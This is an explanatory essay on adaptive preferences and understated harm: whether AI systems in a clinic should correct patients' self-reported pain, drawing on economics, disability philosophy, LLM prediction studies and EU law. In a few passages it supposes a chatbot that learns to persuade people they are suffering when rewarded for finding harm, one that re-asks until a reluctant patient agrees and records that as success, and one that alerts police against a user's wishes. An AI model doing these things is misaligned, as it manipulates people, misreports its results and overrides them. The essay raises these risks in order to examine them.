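$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta r \mid x, \text{target}] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta r \mid x, \text{study}].$$

This could easily be false. Of two people who have been ill for equally long, one may have given up hope while the other kept looking for a cure, and the hopeful one is more likely to join a study. The formula also needs data on every kind of person in the target group. The clinic most wants to know about people who have never had good options, and they are probably the rarest in any study of people whose options improved. Even a good estimate would be an average, which could be far too high or too low for Asha.

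### New houses in Latin American slums

*The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) describes the best experiment on what happens when very poor people gain something better, in this case housing. It studied families in 74 informal settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. Many had dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. A charity called TECHO offered some of the families a prefabricated house of 18 square metres, with a raised floor, solid walls and a tin roof, but no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing. Each house cost less than $1,000, of which the family paid a tenth.

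TECHO couldn't build for everyone, so it held a lottery among the 2,373 eligible households. More than 85% of the families who won an offer received a house, and the rest couldn't afford their share of the cost. Interviewers asked winners and losers how satisfied they were with their homes and quality of life, without mentioning TECHO. By then, winners had been in their new houses for about 16 months on average in some settlements and about 24 months in others, where TECHO had built earlier.

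| Satisfied or very satisfied with | No offer | Offer, about 16 months after building | Offer, about 24 months after building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | 73% | 61% |
| Floor | 37% | 57% | 52% |
| Walls | 30% | 59% | 43% |
| Roof | 32% | 61% | 49% |
| Protection from rain | 29% | 54% | 42% |

After 16 months, the offer of a house had raised satisfaction with life by 20 percentage points. By 24 months the gain had shrunk by 60%, to 8 points. The journal version of the study, *The Half-Life of Happiness* (2018), uses a model to forecast that the whole gain would disappear after 28 months, but the forecast extrapolates beyond most of the data.

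The lottery makes the initial gain very credible. The later fall is less certain, because TECHO did not decide at random which settlements to build in first. But families in the early and late settlements were similarly satisfied before building began. Galiani and colleagues also found no sign that families' income or possessions had declined. The houses had mostly held up too, though there was weak evidence that the walls had deteriorated, and satisfaction with the walls fell the most. The most likely explanation is that people got used to their houses.

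It is less clear whether residents came to enjoy the houses less, or enjoyed them as much as before but raised their standard for "satisfied". Galiani and colleagues point out that differences in how people use the response options do not bias a randomised comparison, provided that receiving a house does not change how they use them. It could do so by raising their expectations.

The experiment also doesn't provide a counterfactual report, because nobody asked the winners to rate their old homes by their new standards. It does show that low expectations had not made these families content. Before construction, only about one in six were satisfied with their walls or roof, and about a quarter with their quality of life. A system that read their answers would have found plenty of distress, but might still have underestimated how much there was.

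### When better options lead to more complaints

Complaints can rise as conditions improve, as they apparently did among the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh. This happens when people's standards rise faster than their conditions improve. For example, the long-term tenant described earlier had a felt harm of 6, which she called "mild" because her "moderate" started at 7. Suppose the landlord repairs half the damp and her felt harm falls to 4. Now that she knows a landlord can fix damp, she adopts the newcomer's standards, by which "moderate" starts at 3, so she reports "moderate" harm. An AI system that judges the repairs by her complaints might then recommend ending them, even though they reduced her felt harm.

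In *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, the same researchers report that families without a new house at first wanted to improve their homes more than families who had received one. Eight months later the difference had disappeared. The researchers interpret this as neighbours wanting to keep up and then giving up, and estimate that the extra aspiration faded by 38% a month. In an article for VoxDev (2018), they suggest that poor people lower aspirations they can't afford to limit frustration. If so, these families formed an adaptive preference within months. But the gap could also have closed partly because families with new houses began to want something better still.

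Seeing a better option is therefore different from having one, and its effect on what a person reports may not last. If the clinic treated Asha's neighbour and then asked Asha about her own pain, she might say "severe" this month and "moderate" again by next year. A counterfactual report should specify what the better options are and how long the person has had them.

### Comparing trade-offs instead of satisfaction

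Some economists try to avoid the problem by asking people what they would give up instead of how satisfied they are. In *What good is happiness?*, Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008) imagine an average graduate in Iceland, with a life expectancy of 81.5 years and an income of $36,510, and an average person without schooling in Sierra Leone, with 41.8 years and $806. Both might report the same satisfaction because each has adapted to their life. Yet both would very probably prefer the life in Iceland, so treating them as equally well off would contradict their own views.

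Fleurbaey and colleagues model a person's satisfaction as depending on their life, their preferences between possible lives, and their aspirations, which come from their past and the people they compare themselves with. They want to keep the preferences and discard the effect of aspirations. One way is to calculate an *equivalent income*, the income that would be just as good for the person as their actual situation if everything except money were at a reference level, such as perfect health (Fleurbaey 2016, *Equivalent income*). *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* (Fleurbaey 2008) calculates this by adding or subtracting what people would pay for changes in the other parts of their lives.

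Suppose Asha and Ben each earn $20,000 a year. Asha would give up $6,600 of it to be free of pain, and Ben would give up $3,600. Asha's equivalent income is $13,400 and Ben's is $16,400, so Asha is worse off, even though she calls her pain "moderate" and he calls his "severe".

Researchers can also estimate these trade-offs from satisfaction surveys. In a simple version, satisfaction is

$$S_i = a_i + \beta \ln y_i - \gamma p_i,$$

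where $y_i$ is income, $p_i$ is 1 for someone in pain and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ is a person's general tendency to report high or low satisfaction. The equivalent income $y_i^*$ gives a person without pain the same satisfaction that they now have with it:

$$a_i + \beta \ln y_i^* = a_i + \beta \ln y_i - \gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y_i^* = y_i\,e^{-\gamma/\beta}.$$

The term $a_i$ cancels, so it doesn't matter if someone gives high scores because she expects little from life. It also doesn't matter if she squeezes all her answers into the middle of the scale, since that shrinks $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the same proportion. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, $y_i^*$ is 67% of income, which is $13,400 for Asha.

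The choice of measure affects who counts as badly off. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* applied the equivalent-income method to a Russian survey that followed people from 1995 to 2003. The groups that were worst off by equivalent income differed from those that were worst off by spending or reported satisfaction.

The method's weakness is that people's trade-offs can adapt too. If Asha can hardly imagine life without pain, she might give up only about 10% of her income to be rid of it. Her equivalent income would then be about $18,100, and Ben would get the place. He would still get it if she earned only $19,000, because her equivalent income would be about $17,200 and his would be $16,400. The method would then classify her as better off than Ben, even though she had worse pain and less money.

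Fleurbaey and colleagues want to respect people's preferences "when they are well informed", which again requires deciding what Asha would want if she knew more. In the Indian experiment by Jyani and colleagues, chronic illness did not make people's trade-offs more tolerant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment did not follow anyone from before their illness began.

Equivalent income also measures how well off someone is overall, which may not be what the clinic needs to know. A healthy man who earns $12,000 has a lower equivalent income than Asha. That could justify giving him a cash benefit first, but he doesn't need a pain clinic.

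### Can a language model imagine the answer?

A language model can give a plausible answer when asked what Asha would say if she had grown up with better options. But the evidence on how well models predict people's actual answers is a reason to be cautious about using this as a shortcut.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested four models on 64,000 World Values Survey participants in 64 countries. They gave each model a description of a participant, including age, income, health and how free the participant felt, and asked it to predict that person's life satisfaction. The models were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. A simple regression was off by 1.37, but it had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers in the same survey.

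All the methods made their largest errors for the least satisfied people, and the language models did especially badly on this group. The models also underestimated how much satisfaction rises with income and with a sense of freedom. A model with this fault would underestimate how much a poor person's satisfaction would change if they gained money or control over their life. Its correction would therefore probably be the wrong size for people with the fewest options.

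The models were worse at predicting satisfaction in poorer countries with less internet access. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would be about as satisfied as similar people in the United States, or more so, but they were much less satisfied. When the researchers told it that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is low, its predictions there improved but remained too high. Its predictions for other regions also changed, which the researchers had not intended.

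Another experiment suggests how such errors arise. The researchers gave models made-up papers claiming, for instance, that listening to unicorn voices makes people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion makes them less so. They then asked about people with habits that none of the papers mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama adjusted their predictions according to how closely the wording resembled each claim. Claude did so much less. If a model works this way, its prediction of what Asha would report in a better life may reflect how people write about such lives, which may not match what people living them would report.

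Newer models have corrected some of these faults. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on data from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. People's satisfaction rose by 0.22 points for each step up a ten-step income ladder. The models predicted a rise of 0.24 to 0.28 points, slightly *overstating* the effect of income.

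The models' predictions still varied too little from person to person. Within income groups, people's answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points, compared with between 0.86 and 1.64 for the predictions. The models roughly identified where very dissatisfied people were most common, but often got the numbers wrong. Any method that makes a single best guess for each person, including ordinary regression, tends to understate variation. This is still a serious problem for a system that looks for the worst-off, because their predicted scores will be too close to everyone else's.

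Powdthavee also asked Claude Sonnet 5 something close to a counterfactual question. For 2,000 of the people, he varied income across all ten levels and left the rest of the description unchanged. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per level. This can't be checked against the survey, because each person answered at only one income. The descriptions could also become odd, because they included answers about recent material hardship, and a person who had gone without necessities might be placed in the richest group. And Claude was predicting how satisfied the person would be with the richer life, whereas a counterfactual report is about the life they have now.

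Even a model that made no errors in these tests would repeat any understatement in people's reports, because the tests use those reports as the correct answers. To test whether a model can estimate what people would report if they had different expectations, developers would need data from people whose expectations actually changed, such as the chatbot users who read facts about pain before rating their own.

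### When asking changes the answer

All these methods assume there is a definite answer to what Asha would say. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems. They cite evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. On this view, asking people about their preferences also influences those preferences.

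A chatbot might ask Asha whether she would still call her pain moderate if she knew that most people sleep through the night. If she then says "severe", the chatbot may have helped her notice something true about her life, or it may have talked her into using a stronger word. The risk of talking her into it grows if developers reward the system for uncovering hidden harm, because it could learn to persuade people that they are suffering. Comparing patients who heard the facts with patients who didn't would measure how much the answers change, but it wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

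Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the system's way of behaving and $\pi_0$ for some baseline, such as minimal intervention. One of their limits is

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max},$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the preferences she would be expected to have with the system and those she would have under the baseline. A second limit applies to the total shift over time.

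This would restrain a manipulative chatbot, but it could also preserve the low expectations that worry the clinic. If the baseline is leaving Asha alone, her resignation counts as neutral and anything that raises her hopes counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that intervention may then be needed to preserve their agency, but someone still has to judge which changes would be improvements.

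They also propose that a system should not increase people's factual errors about matters that shape their preferences, and that it may help reduce those errors where there is reliable evidence. This favours the information version of the counterfactual report. Telling Asha how well people with her condition usually sleep is easier to defend than telling her how much she ought to mind. The clinic should record her rating before telling her, so that it has an answer the conversation has not influenced.

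## When should a mild complaint be taken at its word?

Corrections that help Asha would make the estimate far too high for Mina, who minds the same condition less and accurately describes her pain as "moderate". Research on disability suggests that many people are like Mina.

### Are disabled people happier than outsiders think?

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites an earlier study in which over 70% of stroke survivors rated their health as good or excellent, although most of them still had some disability.

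These figures also include a large minority who were less satisfied. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, cites research in which disabilities acquired later in life often lowered well-being permanently. He also cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. In that survey, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped.

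Griffith University's *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* concludes that the paradox "didn't hold up" in long-term Australian data, because people with fewer or milder disabilities had a better quality of life. But many severely disabled people could rate their lives highly even if mildly disabled people rate theirs higher. The study also used a "preference-based" measure. Researchers using such measures usually ask people what problems they have, then score the answers by how bad the general public thinks those problems are, so the scores reflect outsiders' views.

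There are several possible reasons why disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders do. One is scale shift, since people tend to rate their health relative to others their own age, and answer differently when they know they are being surveyed as patients. But *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that research has ruled this out as the main explanation. Another is that outsiders who imagine being disabled think about what would change, forget what would stay the same, and underestimate how well people adjust. If the adjustment is real, the disabled person's high rating is correct.

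*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who use a feeding tube, proposes another explanation. When asked about their quality of life, these people named the good things they still experienced and did not weigh them against the bad. If this explanation is right, a high rating may be weak evidence of how much harm there is. The study treats constant pain, fatigue and being unable to communicate as special cases because they interfere with having good experiences at all.

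Sometimes researchers can't tell whose rating is mistaken. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that adults with Down syndrome rated their lives higher than their caregivers did. The review suggests that the adults may have had too little experience to compare their lives with anything else, or that the caregivers may have compared the adults' lives with their own. If a patient rates a harm at 3 and her caregiver rates it at 5, the patient may be understating it or the caregiver overstating it. A developer who trained a correction on caregivers' ratings would treat every such gap as the patient's error.

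### Does calling contentment "adaptive" beg the question?

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that disability in itself makes a person neither better nor worse off overall. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), she distinguishes local quality of life, which concerns one part of a life, from overall quality of life. Being gay can make parts of life harder, because of stigma for example, but few people would conclude that gay people who are glad to be gay are wrong about their own lives. Barnes thinks the same can be true of disability. She quotes Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind and felt inclined to refuse a possible cure.

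Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to dismissing such statements as adaptive preferences. As Marsh explains Barnes's argument, Nussbaum's account counts a preference as adaptive only if it is for something worse. Anyone who applies the label to a contented disabled person must therefore assume that disability is bad, which is what that person disputes. Barnes adds that the same reasoning could explain away people's happiness at being gay or female.

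Marsh thinks this shows less than Barnes supposes. A sceptic who sees nothing bad about being gay has no reason to apply the argument there. She may also reasonably hold a belief that she can't prove to someone who disagrees, and she can keep it to herself. A clinic that adds 2 points to Mina's report can't use that defence, because it is acting on its doubts and changing who gets treated. It should therefore be able to give her a reason that she could challenge.

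The charge of begging the question is stronger for deafness than for pain. Barnes herself uses chronic pain as an example of suffering that social awareness could not fully relieve. Jessica Begon thinks even people who have adapted to chronic pain are unlikely to deny the value of a life free from avoidable pain (*What are Adaptive Preferences?*, 2015). So Mina may be content and still want treatment, and the clinic can offer it without calling her contentment a mistake.

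Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further, arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the irrational ones. If Mina gave up hill walking because of her back and joined a choir, her preference passes this test if she thinks about how it came about and still stands by it. Asha's preference for going without treatment fails if she realises that she never sought it only because nobody told her it could work, and wishes she had. The test's weakness is that hardship may have shaped the appraisal too. Someone who believes that treatment is for other people may reflect on that belief and see nothing wrong with it.

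### Can a correction be a form of testimonial injustice?

When a clinic replaces a patient's answer with its own estimate, it may seem to be refusing to believe her. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker 2007) describes a wrong of this kind, which a speaker suffers when a hearer's prejudice leads the hearer to give her less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's main example is from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which white jurors convict Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite clear evidence of his innocence, because they can't bring themselves to believe him. Barnes argues in her *Precis of The Minority Body* that people commit testimonial injustice when they dismiss what disabled people say about valuing their disability.

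Whether a correction does the speaker an injustice depends on the evidence behind it. If the clinic uses Asha's own ratings of Rosa and Dev to work out what she means by "moderate", it can interpret her words without doubting them. Adding 2 points because she comes from a poor district is more questionable. Fricker accepts that hearers have to rely on generalisations about groups when they judge credibility, and that this can be entirely proper. But she says they must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. An American clinic that assumed less educated patients play down their health problems would contradict the evidence, since less educated Americans tended to rate the same health problems as worse.

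Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice excludes innocent mistakes, and even careless ones if there is nothing ethically bad about them. So a developer who estimates the 2 points from a badly chosen sample has not committed testimonial injustice, but Mina's score is still wrong. The clearest danger of testimonial injustice comes from corrections that *lower* estimates. A model that treated Black patients' unexplained knee pain as exaggeration would repeat a familiar prejudice, and the X-ray study suggests that it would often be wrong.

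A patient's authority also depends on what the statement is about. Marsh distinguishes three claims that a disabled person might make: that she values being disabled, that her disability doesn't make her worse off, and that disabled people in general are no worse off than others. Her experience gives her great authority on the first, but the others involve comparisons with lives she hasn't lived. Likewise, Asha is the best authority on how her pain feels, but neither she nor Ben has felt the other's pain. The clinic can doubt that "moderate" and "severe" rank their pain correctly without doubting what either says about their own.

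The AI system should then examine both answers. Marsh points out that everyone adapts, so it is inconsistent to question disabled people's contentment but not one's own. A clinic would make a similar mistake if it asked only its poorest patients to rate vignettes.

### Who is harmed if nobody corrects anything?

Taking every report at face value also harms people. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon (2018) calls the widespread mistrust of underrepresented groups a serious injustice, but warns that if we accept people's satisfaction with deprivation, we may fail to notice or correct the injustice behind it. Her 2015 paper gives figures for Sen's example of widows and widowers in Bengal in 1944, after the famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers. A health service relying on those answers would have treated the men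 first, although Begon writes that the widows were more malnourished.

Nussbaum's solution is a list of central capabilities, opportunities she thinks everyone is entitled to, such as being healthy and well nourished. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), which Begon quotes, she says that social decisions should disregard a habitual preference to go without something on the list but count an equally habitual preference to have it. She discusses educational videos that SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in India, made to show women more of their options. She says that if the videos had taught women to stay hidden at home, nobody would call the resulting preferences an improvement. So unlike the ideal-adviser theories, she doesn't always trust the better-informed preference.

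Begon worries that this is circular. People with reliable preferences are supposed to agree on the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it. She proposes discounting someone's rejection of an opportunity only if they did not have that opportunity when they formed their view. Under this rule, if an adult who has had both good and bad health says that health matters little to her, others should take her view seriously.

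Begon also distinguishes between a preference being a poor guide to what is good for the person and its being a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A widow who goes hungry so her children can eat may be acting rationally and in her own interests, since she cares about them and may need them to look after her later. But her acceptance of hunger is no reason to give her lower priority than a widower who complains more. Likewise, a clinic can decide that everyone with a certain degree of back damage is entitled to be offered treatment, without telling Mina that she is wrong about her own life.

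Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that public institutions should try to change what she calls inappropriately adaptive preferences. Her "deliberative perfectionist" method is perfectionist because it starts from a view of what makes a human life go well, and deliberative because the institution has to work out with the person whether her preference conflicts with that view. On Khader's account, a low distress rating from someone in bad conditions is a reason to start a conversation, which may end with the institution revising its judgment.

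Stramondo's *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* (2021) gives a further reason to look at individuals. Some philosophers define adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy and others by their effect on well-being, but he argues that neither definition supports a blanket claim that disabled people's judgements of their own lives are distorted. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach, but argues that "adaptive preference" covers several different states, which institutions need to tell apart before they intervene. Clinicians need to make similar distinctions. A patient who doesn't know that her pain is treatable needs information, one who has given up needs a credible offer of treatment, and one who is content may need neither.

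### Is it enough to offer help and never impose it?

It seems much easier to justify using a corrected estimate to offer someone help than to override her refusal. This distinction fits the idea of a capability. Begon explains that people should have the opportunity to be well nourished, but how much they eat depends on their own preferences. She adds that most capability theorists think overriding such preferences is either counterproductive or an unacceptable violation of autonomy. The clinic could therefore use its corrected estimate to decide whom to invite, and let each patient decide whether to come.

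Offering help works well when it takes nothing away from other people. A chatbot can tell every user with a mild complaint and a worrying scan that treatment exists. If it is wrong about Mina, she loses a minute.

But the clinic has one free place, so offering it to one patient means withholding it from another. With the 2-point correction and her scan, Mina would score 7.2 to Ben's 4.6 and would get the offer even though he suffers more. The clinic would be overruling Ben's claim because of a guess about Mina, even though it wouldn't be overriding her wishes. Fricker says that credibility, unlike health care, is not generally in short supply, so a hearer can normally believe one speaker without disbelieving another. But she also calls Tom Robinson's trial a "zero-sum contest" between his word and his accuser's, and a clinic creates a similar contest when it ranks patients for a single place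 by what they say.

The clinic can work out how sure it needs to be. Suppose that treatment removes all of a patient's harm, and that a woman with Asha's answers and scan has probability $p$ of being like Asha, with a felt harm of 7, and otherwise is like Mina, with a felt harm of 4. Giving her the place relieves more suffering on average than giving it to Ben if

$$7p + 4(1-p) > 5,$$

which means that $p$ must be above $\tfrac13$. At even odds, she is the better choice by half a point on average, but half the time the clinic would be passing over Ben for someone who suffers less than he does. If a further question could show for certain which kind of patient she is, the clinic would relieve $7p + 5(1-p)$ on average. At even odds that is 6 points, compared with 5.5 if it gives her the place without asking. Asking is most valuable when $p$ is exactly $\tfrac13$, because the clinic then has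 no other reason to choose one patient over the other.

Refusals can correct some of these errors. If Mina decides that she manages well enough, she may decline, and the place goes to Ben. But Asha may decline too, because nothing has ever worked for her, and then the patient who needs the place most would miss out.

The distinction also fails when a higher estimate leads to something the patient can't refuse. Suppose a mental health chatbot infers that a man who says he is "a bit low" is desperate, and automatically alerts the police. It has used the corrected estimate to override him, even if the developers describe a police visit as help. A note such as "understates her pain" may also stay on a patient's record, where other people can use it for purposes she never agreed to.

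Correcting for underreported harm can reduce the help someone gets. Some health services compare treatments by the healthy years they add, using values like those from the time trade-off method. Suppose a disabled woman values her current health at 0.9. An operation that lets her live ten years longer then counts as 9 healthy years. If the health service decides she has merely adapted and lowers the value to 0.6, the same operation counts as only 6, and she could lose it to someone whose operation adds 8. Marsh mentions the opposite risk, that too positive a view of disability could lead to fewer resources and accommodations. The same correction can therefore raise a person's priority for pain relief and lower it for life-saving surgery, so developers shouldn't carry it over from one decision to the other.

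### What can a system do without overriding anyone?

The clinic's chatbot could start by asking both Asha and Mina for concrete facts, such as how often they wake at night, whether they can carry their shopping and what they have stopped doing because of their backs. It also needs to ask how much these things bother them, because facts about function may not distinguish the two women. Asha might say she dreads every night, while Mina might say she reads until she falls asleep again. Both can still describe their pain as "moderate", and the clinic will have learned something about what each of them means by the word.

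The chatbot could then describe what is available, including how often the treatment works, how long it takes, what it costs and what its side effects are. It should not promise what the clinic can't provide. If there is only one place, the chatbot should tell the patient that other people are waiting and that they may not get it.

After that, the chatbot can reasonably ask once more whether she wants treatment, because she now knows more than she did the first time. But people sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, as participants did when Keswani and colleagues repeated the same choices about kidney patients. Suppose a patient who doesn't want treatment has a 10% chance of saying yes each time, independently of her earlier answers. A chatbot that asks five times will get at least one yes from 41% of such patients. If it treats the first yes as final, it will recruit many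 people who don't want treatment and record this as a success.

If she still says no, the chatbot can ask why and make clear that she doesn't have to answer. She may be unable to take time off work, in which case an evening appointment might help. She may think the treatment won't work, and the clinic can tell her if she is mistaken. Or the pain may not bother her enough for her to want treatment, in which case there is nothing left to correct.

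A chatbot can accept a refusal without changing its medical advice. When the simulated patient in Kenya played down her baby's reduced movements, the chatbot could have accepted that it could not make her go to hospital and still told her that she needed urgent care. Asha's back is less urgent. The clinic can give the place to Ben, tell her how to return if she changes her mind, and keep her original estimate on file. It should not record her refusal as evidence that she was in little pain, because a model trained on that record would learn to offer less to patients like her.

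## How should a correction be applied to individuals and tested?

Suppose a careful study finds that people from Asha's district understate their pain by 1 point on average. The clinic could then add 1 point to each resident's report. But if understatement varies from person to person along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 31% of the district's patients don't understate their pain at all, and the clinic would raise their scores too.

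The extra point makes the estimate worse for anyone who understates by less than half a point, which is 40% of the group. The 16% who understate by more than 3 points still have scores more than 2 points too low. Overall, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls only from 2.2 points to 2. The correction is still useful for deciding whether the district needs a second branch, because individual errors largely cancel in an average. It is much less useful for choosing between two patients, and it can't change their order if both come from the district.

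### Shrinkage

The clinic could instead estimate each patient's understatement separately, for instance from her ratings of Rosa and Dev. But Benjamin and colleagues showed that corrections for individuals are noisy when they are based on a few questions. Suppose Asha's answers suggest that she understates her pain by 4 points, and that such estimates have a typical error of 3 points. A clinic that relied on these estimates alone would be less accurate on average than one that corrected nothing.

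Statisticians deal with this problem by *shrinkage*, which mixes the noisy estimate for one person with the average for her group:

$$\hat s_i = w\,d_i + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the estimate from the person's own answers and $\mu$ is the group's average understatement. The weight $w$ depends on how much people in the group really differ ($\tau^2 = 4$ in this example) and how noisy the individual estimates are ($\sigma^2 = 9$). Asha's own answers therefore get 31% of the weight.

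| Method | Points added for Asha | Typical error across the group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 2.2 |
| Same correction for everyone | 1 | 2.0 |
| Own answers only | 4 | 3.0 |
| Shrinkage | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Shrinkage, with half the error in each person's estimate | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Shrinkage has the smallest typical error, but it leaves larger errors for people far from their group's average. Asha really understates her pain by 3.5 points, so she is still 1.6 points too low after the first version. On average, someone who understates by 5 points would get a correction of only 2.2, while someone who doesn't understate at all would get 0.7. The largest errors therefore affect the people the clinic is most worried about. To limit these errors, the clinic could treat a large individual estimate as a reason to examine the patient, instead of relying on the shrunken number. It could also ask about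 more vignettes, although halving the error would take about four times as many.

There is still good reason to shrink extreme scores. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half after the researchers accounted for response errors and differences in scale use, so many people with extreme ratings probably had less extreme well-being than those ratings suggested.

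Benjamin and colleagues point out that comparing each answer with the same person's average answer, a shortcut that needs no vignettes, confuses how someone uses the scale with how they really differ from others. If everything in Asha's life is going badly, her average will reflect that, and severe pain will look normal for her.

### Stereotyping and privacy

Under shrinkage, two patients who give identical answers can get different scores because they belong to different groups. If people from Ben's district don't understate their pain on average, a patient from Asha's district would score about 0.7 points higher than a patient from Ben's who gave the same answers. This is stereotyping, even if the group averages are right. Better individual evidence narrows the gap, to about 0.4 points if the error in each person's estimate is halved.

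The clinic also has to decide which group a patient belongs to. Asha's district, sex, level of schooling and family history of working through pain could each suggest a different correction, and some of those corrections could go in opposite directions.

To apply group corrections, a clinic would need to know things patients may not want to disclose, such as whether they grew up poor. Asking could put off people who already expect little from doctors. Guessing from an address or a surname avoids the question but gives patients no chance to refuse. A safer approach is to ask everyone the same calibration questions and use group data mainly to check whether the resulting scores are fair.

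### What does EU law allow?

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers healthcare, social benefits and housing, prohibits treating someone less favourably because of their racial or ethnic origin. If the clinic added a point for patients of one ethnic origin, Ben could argue that he had lost the place because of his own origin. The directive lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, so the outcome would depend partly on national law. A correction by district could raise the same problem if most people in the district share an origin, because the directive also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

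Making no correction also carries a legal risk. Ranking patients by their own words looks neutral but could disadvantage an ethnic group whose members tend to understate their pain. The clinic would have to show that the rule was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, which would be harder if the clinic could have asked every patient to rate Rosa and Dev. The directive doesn't cover discrimination based on poverty or schooling as such.

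The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version. The ban has applied since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. It doesn't cover written text, and the Act doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions. The clinic's chatbot may therefore read Asha's typed messages for signs of distress, but an employer may not normally monitor its staff's voices for them.

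Elsewhere, the Act classifies emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk, so it is legal but subject to extra duties. Data protection law can still restrict it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, so a developer can't have software guess a caller's race from her voice to choose a correction.

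A system that reads only text can also be high-risk, depending on what it decides. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare, and systems for emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples including ranking applicants for social housing by urgency, dividing up limited hours of home care and judging urgency in mental health chats. But a system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the healthcare category, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. So whether a system offers help to everyone or ranks people for it matters legally as well as ethically.

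Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, the duties for these high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The same regulation added Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, which lets organisations use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. They may do this only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article also covers systems that aren't high-risk, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias in them. Its deletion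 rule suits an occasional audit much better than a correction that needs every new patient's ethnicity indefinitely.

### Strategic answers

Vignettes also become less reliable when people can gain from their answers. On the slider, Ben rated himself at 65, Rosa at 30 and Dev at 63, which gave him a corrected level of 1.1, compared with Asha's 1.7. If he learns how the formula works, he can rate Dev at 45 instead. His level then rises to 35/15, or about 2.3, and he gets the place without exaggerating his own pain.

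A clinic that suspects exaggeration might subtract something from every complaint. Take three patients who all have a felt harm of 5, and a clinic that offers treatment to anyone who scores at least 3:

| | Report | After a 2-point discount |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates by 2 points | 7 | 5 |
| Reports accurately | 5 | 3 |
| Understates by 2 points | 3 | 1 |

The discount gives the right score only to the person who exaggerated. The person who understated now has a score 4 points too low and loses the offer of treatment. If the clinic has only one place, the discount doesn't change who gets it, because subtracting the same amount from everyone leaves the exaggerator with the highest score. Anyone who hears about the discount can also add 2 more points next time. Someone like Asha, who doesn't think of her pain as severe, is the least likely to do so.

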